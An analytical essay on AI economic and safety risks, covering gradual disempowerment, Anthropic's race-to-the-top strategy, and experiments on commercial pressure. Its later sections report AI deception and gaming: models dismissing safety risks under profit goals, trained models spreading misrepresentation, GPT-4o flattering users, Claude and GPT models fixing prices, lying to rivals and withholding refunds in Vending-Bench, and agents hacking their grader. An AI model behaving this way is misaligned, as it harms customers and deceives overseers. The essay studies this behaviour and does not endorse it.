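In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from 2025, Tom Davidson argues that people wouldn't lose economic power just because they stopped earning wages. They would still own the capital, and well-aligned AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned income, governments could tax it. Well-aligned systems could also advise people truthfully about their interests and warn them early if they were losing control. Davidson doubts that a few dozen heads of state and company bosses with access to such advice would compete so viciously that they all lost power. He guesses that if technical alignment succeeds, this outcome is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among people.

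Davidson accepts, though, that only a small fraction of people would own much capital. For somebody with no shares and no job, it may make little difference whether a machine or a billionaire makes the decisions. His criticism is therefore quite strong against the claim that *everyone* loses influence, but it doesn't rebut the claim that most people do. His scenario is also close to what Drago and Laine fear.

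Living on capital or benefits is also risky. A worker who loses her savings can earn more money, but a person who has only an investment account depends entirely on the state to protect it.

Honest advice helps people who don't know what is happening to them, but it isn't enough for the port manager, whose competitors will undercut her even if her adviser explains the long-term consequences perfectly. She needs an agreement or a law that also binds the other ports. AI systems might help negotiate one, and Davidson thinks agreement would be easier because there are few leading states and companies.

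People may also not want the advice. In the strongest opposing case Davidson could construct, about twenty frontier companies compete across several rival blocs, and many customers prefer an assistant that plays down the long-term danger. A few companies still sell truthful assistants, but customers who choose them own a shrinking share of the economy because they are less eager to hand over control to AI. This scenario is easy to imagine because companies already sell flattering chatbots, though Davidson finds it less likely than the concentration of power.

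Even a generous payment to everyone may not fully compensate people for lost influence. Under the second welfare theorem, a standard result in economics, a government can in principle reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) shows that the theorem needs extra conditions when people have rights that no quantity of goods can replace. If a woman would not give up her say in public decisions for any sum, a monthly cheque cannot make up for losing it. The paper assumes that such rights exist and doesn't show how many people feel this way.

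### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, and include only feedback loops that make matters worse. Real societies also produce strikes, boycotts, new parties and panics, and people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. For instance, if enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička calls the equivalent for AI a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, perhaps before the technology arrives.

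This is a serious objection because people have the most leverage before automation is complete. Dockers who expect automated cranes to replace them in five years can strike today, while the port still needs them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* applies similar reasoning to governments, urging them to tax AI before they lose their incentive to care about citizens. But a strike also gives the port's owners another reason to buy the cranes. Jedlička shows that people are unlikely to lose influence without resisting, but not that their resistance would succeed.

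Another critique, the Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions whether institutions today serve people well enough for the argument's starting point to hold. Kulveit and colleagues assume that societies can notice when institutions go wrong and correct them. If public understanding has already deteriorated, people may fail to recognise the problem or to act together against it. This makes the danger less new but also weakens the replies that rely on voters.

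Early signs might appear in how people use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for "situational disempowerment", in which someone comes away with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. Taking a chatbot's advice doesn't automatically count, since the advice may be good. The study distinguishes situational disempowerment from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so finding it in conversations wouldn't show that the larger process had begun. The study also suggests an intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. During that stage, some people would still be valuable workers and might have little interest in slowing things down for the rest.

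### Why a superintelligence might not take everything

Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that if people lose control to a machine that is indifferent to them, it might still leave them something out of self-interest. In his example, the machine seeks zinc that people own and can either buy it or steal it. The machine buys the zinc if governments can punish theft at a cost lower than the loss from the theft. Thompson then drops the assumption that governments can punish the machine, and asks what else could restrain one that is stronger than any government.

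Competition could limit how much superintelligent systems take from people. If several systems control different territories, people can move away from the one that takes the most. Each system then does better by "skimming", or taking little enough that people stay. This works only if a rival would treat people better and the systems don't collude.

A single system with no rivals has a different reason for restraint, because it has a stake in everything people will produce in future. Suppose people mine 100 tonnes of zinc a year. If the machine takes all of it, they lose heart and mine only 10 tonnes in each later year, which it also takes. If it takes 30 tonnes a year as a tax, they keep mining 100. The machine prefers to tax when

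*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *S* is the first year's haul from stealing, *s* is the haul in each later year, *T* is the yearly tax, and *δ* is the machine's discount factor, which is higher the more patient it is. Here it taxes if *δ* is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. At *δ* = 0.9, taxing is worth 300 tonnes to it and stealing 190. At *δ* = 0.5, taxing is worth only 60 and stealing 110. Thompson expects a machine with backup copies and no natural lifespan to be patient. He warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers favour as a way to discourage them from seeking power, could make a powerful one more predatory.

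Finally, Thompson considers a machine that gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by mining just enough for themselves, since the machine can't steal zinc that is still in the ground. To get more, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. It will do so if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as whatever else it could do with its time. Thompson bases this on a study of precolonial west central Africa, where bandits and producers traded on credit in a similar way.

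Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the machine nor leave, and the machine has no patience. The argument counters the assumption that a powerful and indifferent machine must destroy everyone. It is much less reassuring about disempowerment, because under the tax people survive as subjects who have no say in how much the machine takes. He acknowledges that the same reasoning covers slavery, in which a patient owner would provide food and healthcare to keep output high. A machine that could enslave people might also not need to buy on credit, since it could force them to mine.

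The models also assume that the machine wants what people produce, which theorists of gradual disempowerment expect to change. Thompson answers with comparative advantage: even if the machine is better at mining, it may leave the mining to people because its time is worth more elsewhere. But as in Pueyo's example of food prices, people and machines may compete for the same land and energy. If a field can either feed miners who produce one tonne of zinc or hold solar panels for robots that produce five, the machine gains by replacing the miners, provided it is strong enough to take the field. A patient machine would also be more willing to spend years building the robots.

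Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient machine, which would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a side effect of its projects. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. It's hard to see what they could pay with if the machine had no use for anything they owned or made.

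## The view that commerce can serve safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with critics of commercial AI that competition for customers can lead companies to neglect safety, with serious results. But he thinks a company can use the same competition to make its rivals more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls wondering, long before Anthropic existed, whether to work on AI at all. Some people spoke as though building it carried a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei decided that the chance depended on how developers trained, tested and released their models, so a careful developer could lower it.

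### How one company might improve the others

A careful company makes its own models safer, but other companies will keep building theirs. Amodei's answer is the **race to the top**, his name for competition in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he described the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety.

Anthropic publishes safety techniques that anyone can copy, and reports on its models' risks that help outsiders judge the whole industry. Amodei describes in most detail how hiring spreads responsible practices. Many recruits have told him they chose Anthropic because of one such practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Customers and the press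 sometimes have the same effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody coordinates it.

The mechanism works only if a company loses enough by skipping safety tests, as the earlier example of two chatbot companies shows. Each earned $10 million if both tested and $7 million if neither did, but a company that skipped the tests alone earned $14 million and left its rival with $4 million. Suppose engineers prefer careful employers, so a company that skips the tests while its rival runs them loses staff worth $5 million. That company now earns $9 million, less than the $10 million it would earn by testing too. A company that starts testing therefore gives up $3 million in the first round, but its rival follows, and both then earn $3 million more per round than before. If the lost staff were worth only $2 million, the rival would earn $12 million by skipping the tests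 and would continue to do so.

So the race to the top needs a company that will go first at a loss and recruits valuable enough to make the others follow. The second condition is plausible in AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the internet politics scholar Karpf (2026) mentions that Anthropic's competitors have attracted top engineers with salaries of eight or nine figures. But recruits must also care about safety and be able to tell which company takes it seriously, like the shoppers who would pay extra for a shirt from a decent factory.

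### The cost of being ahead

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

Suppose safety researchers need four years of work before AI reaches some dangerous level, and would have four years without the careful company. If the company takes the lead and its rivals rush to catch up, only three years might remain. Its influence would then have to make each year of safety work a third more productive to make up for the lost time. In second place, it might speed up the field less, leaving three and a half years, and an improvement of about 14% would be enough. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. When Amodei writes that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", he is making his own estimate of how much the company speeds up the field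 and how much it helps safety work.

He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works when a company is behind, though less powerfully. Anthropic has at times seemed more worried about losing the lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better. Calvin also objected to the company's $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, which Amodei called ordinary business.

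Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money. It had backed SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when supporting regulation was politically risky. It had put strict biology filters on its models, delayed its model Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The choices are decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. They don't show that its rivals followed, and Anthropic's justification for being in the lead depends on that.

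Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, draws a harsher conclusion from this tension. He argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks raising everyone to that standard would do little to make up for speeding everyone up. Anthropic's approach is much more attractive to someone who thinks careful engineering can make AI safe, as Amodei does. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also opposes a general halt because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because people would lose its benefits. But he now wants the industry to slow down, since AI has begun to speed up its own development.

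### Why OpenAI continues

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a partly similar defence in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that OpenAI concluded around 2017 that progress in AI came mainly from computing power. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence how powerful AI would affect the world. He gives the same reason for now directing OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, but he does not think the research community should greatly accelerate. He favours both steering the process and agreeing to slow down.

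The strongest argument Pachocki sees for quickly training much smarter models is defence. Current models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he expects some future agents to pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop such agents in real time. He also points out that safety methods have often grown out of general progress. For example, developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once models reasoned in writing.

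If every company accepts the argument from defence, each will build a stronger model to protect the world from the others' models, and each new model will add to the danger that the next is meant to counter. Pachocki seems aware of this, since he warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument from research is also weaker than it was. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research. If he is right, researchers have plenty to study without a smarter model.

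Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. On the day his essay appeared, the company reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own work.

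### What would show that rivals had changed?

Most of the evidence that the race to the top works is Amodei's own account. He is well placed to hear what recruits say, but he has asked them to say it, and he is less well placed to see why a rival changed its policy. Mowshowitz adds that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they influenced her. Her praise may then mislead the company she turned down about what attracts recruits. The practice could still spread, but it might not last once the rival noticed that dropping it did not hurt recruiting.

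Published safety policies are probably the best-known example of a practice that may have spread from one AI company to others. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger models to stronger safeguards, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one the following May. This order fits Amodei's account. But the British government had asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and another summit, in Seoul, took place days after Google DeepMind's framework came out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have published similar policies without Anthropic's example.

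In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. If other companies now do the same, it will again be hard to tell whether they are copying Anthropic or responding to the White House, which has since advocated similar steps.

Better evidence would come from a costly practice that no government had requested. If the companies that compete with Anthropic for the same engineers adopted it sooner than those that don't, hiring would be a likely cause. Minutes or emails in which a rival's managers discussed lost recruits would be even stronger evidence. Researchers would also need to check what the practice did, because a company can copy a policy's title without its restrictions. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly critical essay by CA23 (2026), accepts that Anthropic has "probably" improved some of its competitors' practices,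 and that level of confidence seems about right.

If rivals do imitate the leader, they may also imitate it when it drops safety commitments. One of Calvin's complaints is that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy abandoned the company's promises to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

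Many critics doubt that the companies mean what they say about danger. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin, uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A warning that a machine could kill everyone implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and so that investors should want a share of it. Seymour does not accuse individual researchers of lying. He believes that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, spoke in good faith, as did Evan Hubinger, who stayed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. But he objects that the warning also works as an excuse to build AI, on the reasoning that if it is this dangerous, conscientious people had better build it before worse people do.

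Seymour also thinks the warnings rest on a confusion. He argues that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat, so researchers who speak of its "goals" are only describing regular behaviour. In his view, it can't develop further goals, such as self-preservation, from goals it never had. He may be right about the model's inner life, but the danger doesn't depend on that. A chess program can take its opponent's queen without wanting anything. The OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July also tried to hack the system that was grading them, and the harm to the company didn't depend on whether the agents had real desires.

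The World Socialist Web Site's *Behind the "A.I. Catastrophe" stampede* (2026) accepts that the dangers are real but objects to how powerful people use them. It compares the alarm to the warnings about a "mushroom cloud" before the invasion of Iraq, and accuses the companies of trying to prevent binding rules by offering evaluators they choose themselves. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which large companies shape regulation to keep out small ones. A rule requiring $20 million of testing for each model would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue a thousandth of that amount, but would ruin a start-up that had raised only $15 million.

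The suspicion of regulatory capture is easier to check than most, because anyone can look up which companies the rules cover. The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Anthropic but not start-ups. A licensing system that applied to all developers would look much more like capture.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all such stories "clearly false". He first says that experts outside the large companies are just as worried as those inside, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. By his account, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

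The previous year's edition of the survey gives a lower figure for the question he quotes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. With a median of 5%, at most half of them can have answered 10% or above. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers. The survey also included other versions of the question, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

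If Alexander's figure refers to the same wording, the median must have at least doubled in a year. Opinion may have moved that fast, or he may have used answers to a different version of the question. The 2023 results do support him on research priorities, since they show broad agreement that work on reducing risks deserves more attention. A safer claim is that roughly 40% to 50% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. Even 38% is far too many for a few companies' marketing to explain.

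But a total for all researchers can't show that outsiders are as worried as company staff. That would require separate figures for each group. The same limit applies to a newer survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, respondents had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

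The individual cases are better evidence of sincerity. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano left the company in 2021, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Coxon gave up shares too. In the resignation thread quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he insisted that "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. A company that used fear as advertising would want them to sound more alarmed in public. Former employees aren't fully independent witnesses, since they learned to think about AI among the people they now criticise, but they gain nothing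 from a higher share price.

Alexander's second argument is that the leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. In a transcript from October 2013, Amodei discussed the danger with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He had no job in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He can't have invented these fears to sell a product that came years later. Seymour knows some of this history but reads it differently, because the same fears, which could be both sincere and useful for raising money, helped to justify founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind.

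Alexander's third argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Warnings obviously can hurt a company, since they invite regulation and lawsuits and may frighten customers, and a company that wants to advertise a powerful model can demonstrate it instead. But warnings of extinction may worry investors less than one would expect. An investor who sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone has no reason to move her money into government bonds, which would be worthless then too. She might even pay more for AI shares if the warning convinced her that the technology was powerful. So the warnings aren't obviously bad for business. Their net effect on a company's value is an empirical question, but Alexander's case that they are sincere is strong without this argument.

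A selfish motive would not make the danger less real. A locksmith who warns residents about burglars hopes to sell locks, but they should still look at the burglary figures.

### A sincere man in the wrong job

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but does not want him to set the pace of AI. He argues that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals adopt tests it already runs, and that the company can revise the proposals whenever they get in its way.

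Karpf's best example is the outside evaluators, whose salaries somebody has to pay. If Anthropic's investors pay them as much as its staff, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers they sit beside, the good ones will soon apply for engineering jobs. Bank supervisors also work alongside the staff they watch, but they can rely on the law and the threat of heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that support to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron.

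Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei would trust the industry to regulate itself, because in the same essay Amodei asked governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators. Amodei could also answer that Anthropic must raise money because the race to the top works best when Anthropic is one of the leaders. But that answer would excuse almost any profitable decision, from a share sale to a larger data centre. It is persuasive only if Anthropic also says in advance which profitable things it will not do, and somebody outside the company can check whether it does them.

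### Sincerity and incentives

In the example of the two chatbot companies, without the engineers who prefer careful employers, a company that skips the tests earns $4 million more if its rival tests and $3 million more if it doesn't. A manager who sincerely cares about safety, and would give up $2 million for it, still skips the tests. One who would give up $5 million runs them, but must then explain to investors why the company earned $4 million instead of $7 million. If skipping the tests brings a $5 million fine, even a manager who cares nothing about safety will run them every time.

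Evidence that Amodei or Pachocki is sincere settles less than either side of the dispute over marketing tends to assume. It makes their factual warnings more credible, but it doesn't tell us what their companies will do when caution becomes expensive. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

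Alexander retells an early example from OpenAI, where Amodei hired a lawyer named Page Hedley in 2017. Hedley suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Brockman could have taken the danger seriously and still focused on this, because more money would have helped OpenAI in particular, rather than everyone, as a coalition would have.

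The race to the top is an attempt to change those incentives, and so is lobbying for laws that bind every company. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who builds superintelligence on the grounds that they are safer than the competition has a greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. By that standard, Anthropic's lobbying matters more than its leaders' private fears. In October somebody leaked a federal bill that the company had drafted, and Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft only put existing ideas into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. The following month, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

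## Do profit goals make AI systems behave worse?

Commercial pressure can affect a model's behaviour in two ways. A company can give the model a **profit mandate**, an instruction that its main objective is to maximise the company's profit. It can also train the model on a commercial proxy, such as sales or users' approval. The effects of training are harder to undo, because the model keeps its learned habits wherever people use it, while a company can quickly delete an instruction. Researchers have tested both, though mostly with small or older models and imaginary companies.

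### A profit mandate and a safety report

In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight language models the job of financial assistant at a fictional cleaning-products company with annual revenue of $85 million. In each trial, the model read one internal report about a problem and filled in a form about how severe it was, what to do about it and whether the board needed to know.

One report covers workplace accidents, which rose from one in the first quarter to two in the second and four in the third. The safety coordinator points out that four is below the threshold of five for reporting accidents to the board, and that the company's accident rate is slightly better than the industry average. But the company's written policies, which the model also sees, call for alerting the board to trends that could foreshadow a serious incident. A sensible reader could reasonably decide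 either to alert the board or not to. The other two reports, about near-accidents on one shift and the hazard label for a bathroom cleaner, are similarly ambiguous, and in each a company expert offers a reassuring explanation.

The models worked under three sets of instructions. The first gave no overall goal. The second told the model that its primary objective was to maximise profitability, and that it would be judged on how well it avoided both escalating routine matters and missing serious risks. The third also listed what each mistake would cost. None of the instructions told the model to play down danger. Repeating every combination 50 times gave 3,600 trials. Three language models, one of them also among the eight tested, then judged whether each answer dismissed the risk.

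| | No goal | Profit mandate | Profit mandate with costs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended alerting the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Change in risk-dismissing judgements | n/a | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |
| Acknowledged the risk, then excused it on financial grounds | 6.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

More than 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risks, but the profit mandate changed how the models reasoned about them. Without the mandate, 56% of the reasoning used money as an argument for caution, for example because a lawsuit would cost far more than an investigation. With it, that figure fell to 46%, while the share using money to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%. According to So, this is comparable to motivated reasoning in people, who can examine the evidence and still talk themselves into the conclusion they wanted.

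The models also rated the same reports as less severe under a profit mandate. The mandate might have changed how dangerous the situation seemed to them, as So believes. But the form didn't specify whether "severity" meant harm to workers or to the business, and a model with a profit goal could reasonably read it as the second.

The scoring seems sound. Two people checked which of 100 answers were dismissive, and the judges agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. The effect was almost the same, at 6.7 points, when the judges could not see the models' reasoning. It is harder to say how many of the extra dismissals were mistakes, because So chose reports with no clearly right answer. A board that hears about three quarters of all borderline reports may be hearing about too many of them. Researchers could settle this with old reports from real companies,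 where they know which warnings came before a serious accident.

One might also object that the models were just following orders. One reply is that the managers had asked to hear about serious risks, so they would not endorse an assistant that explains those risks away. If that is right, direct alignment has failed. If the managers would secretly prefer not to know, the assistant is serving them well but failing the workers.

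### Growth, efficiency and diligence

So's second experiment ran 3,240 trials on four of the models, without the warnings about escalating too much or too little, and varied only the goal. The profit goal still raised risk-dismissing judgements by 8.3 points. But "maximize growth" and "maximize efficiency" each raised them by 9.7 points, asking for sound business judgement raised them by 7.2, and asking for reasonable diligence raised them by 6.1. A goal of safety alone made almost no difference, at 0.6 points.

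The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, which is too wide to rank growth, efficiency and profit. They do suggest that profit is too narrow an explanation. A public hospital or tax office has no shareholders, but it might well tell its model to maximise efficiency and would then have the same problem. The result for growth gives post-growth economists some support, but reasonable diligence is not a particularly capitalist goal.

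Because the safety goal had no effect, So concludes that the direction of the goal matters. But perhaps giving a model almost any goal makes it more willing to settle a borderline case by itself, and the safety goal cancels this by also making it more cautious. Testing an irrelevant goal, such as writing clearly, would help distinguish the two explanations. If it also raised dismissals by six or seven points, the content of business goals would matter less than So thinks. Under either explanation, adding a word about safety is not a dependable fix, since a goal of profit plus safety still raised dismissals by 6.4 points.

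The effect also varied widely between models. In the main experiment, the profit mandate raised dismissals by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini. DeepSeek-R1 shifted by 12 points, but only when the mandate didn't list costs. Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 barely moved under either mandate.

A profit mandate therefore doesn't have to make a model more dismissive, and good training may be able to prevent it. But the experiment compared finished models, so it can't show why three of them didn't become more dismissive. Some may already have been dismissing nearly every report of some kind, which left little room for an increase. Longer reasoning may also help. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned at length, though this is weak evidence because there were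 only ten trials per combination. Longer reasoning also costs more, so a company trying to save money might turn it off.

Eight models is also a small sample. When So accounted for the similarity between trials of the same model, the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in one version of the analysis. The effect did reappear in five other industries, where it averaged 12 points and ranged from 5.8 in healthcare to 20 in advice on mergers. All eight models are old by the standards of December 2026, and each read one document in isolation, whereas a real assistant could consult other documents and colleagues.

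### Training models to win customers

So's experiments changed a model's instructions, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes or attract attention on social media. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch.

For the sales task, a model read the description of a real product from Amazon and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers kept the winning pitch and trained the model to make such pitches more likely, by minimising

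*L* = −log *π*(*m* | *a*)

where *a* is the product description, *m* is the winning pitch and *π* is the probability that the model gives to writing it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the pitch is true. If a false pitch wins, the model learns from it exactly as it would from a true one, so accuracy is in the same position as clean air in the earlier example of a town whose machine counted only consumer goods. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments on both pitches.

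The trained models usually won more often. They also usually produced more harmful content, although their instructions told them to be truthful. These are the rates before and after the second version of the training:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
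| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, a trained model made up the claim that a watch case was silicone. In a post about a bombing that had killed at least 78 people, another put the number at 80. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The largest, which El and Zou report as a relative increase of 188.6%, amounts to about three more affected posts in every hundred. For a company that publishes a million posts, that would still be about 30,000.

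The link between winning and lying is looser than the study's summary makes it appear. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. After the simpler version, Llama won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained model, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. After the version with customers' comments, it won 55.9%, and misrepresentation rose by 14%. Training on popularity did nothing to discourage lies, but it did not always reward them. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any extra sales, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

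Some of the increase might also come from the training process rather than the competition. Researchers could check this by training a third group of models on pitches picked at random. If misrepresentation rose as much in that group, customers' preferences would not be the cause. Populist rhetoric is a doubtful measure of misalignment, since a candidate may want the model to use it.

El and Zou checked whether real people shared the simulated customers' tastes. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time. This supports the simulation as a model of what persuades people, though it doesn't show that the false claims did the persuading. The comparisons also stop at the moment of choice, whereas a real customer would later find that the case wasn't silicone and perhaps return it.

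### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using training based partly on users' approval. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, so OpenAI withdrew the update.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

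Before OpenAI launched the GPT‑4o update, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the problem, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

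OpenAI used users' approval as a proxy twice, first to train the model and then to decide whether to release it. The second use made errors from the first harder to correct, because a model that had learned to please users would do well on a test of whether users were pleased. The chatbot company that charged by the minute would make the same mistake if it judged its nine-minute tax answers by how long customers used the chatbot.

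This is better evidence that training on approval can go wrong than a simulation is, but it is weaker evidence about profit. Thumbs-up ratings don't measure sales, and training on people's preferences can produce flattery even without a profit motive. OpenAI had a commercial reason to please its users, but it also had a commercial reason to withdraw an embarrassing product. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics looked good.

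### Models that run a shop

The safety-testing company Andon Labs gives models much more freedom in its Vending-Bench tests, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

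Claude models have repeatedly made money dishonestly on Vending-Bench. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Its successor, Opus 4.7, and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, also fixed prices and lied about paying refunds. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8, which followed in May 2026, still fixed prices but did so less often and largely gave up the other tactics.

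The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. That summer, Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was not much more reliable in the same contest. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

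Not all of this dishonesty hurts customers. A model that breaks a price-fixing deal has lied to its rivals, but the people buying water pay less. The refunds are a simpler case, because the customer loses money and the shop keeps it.

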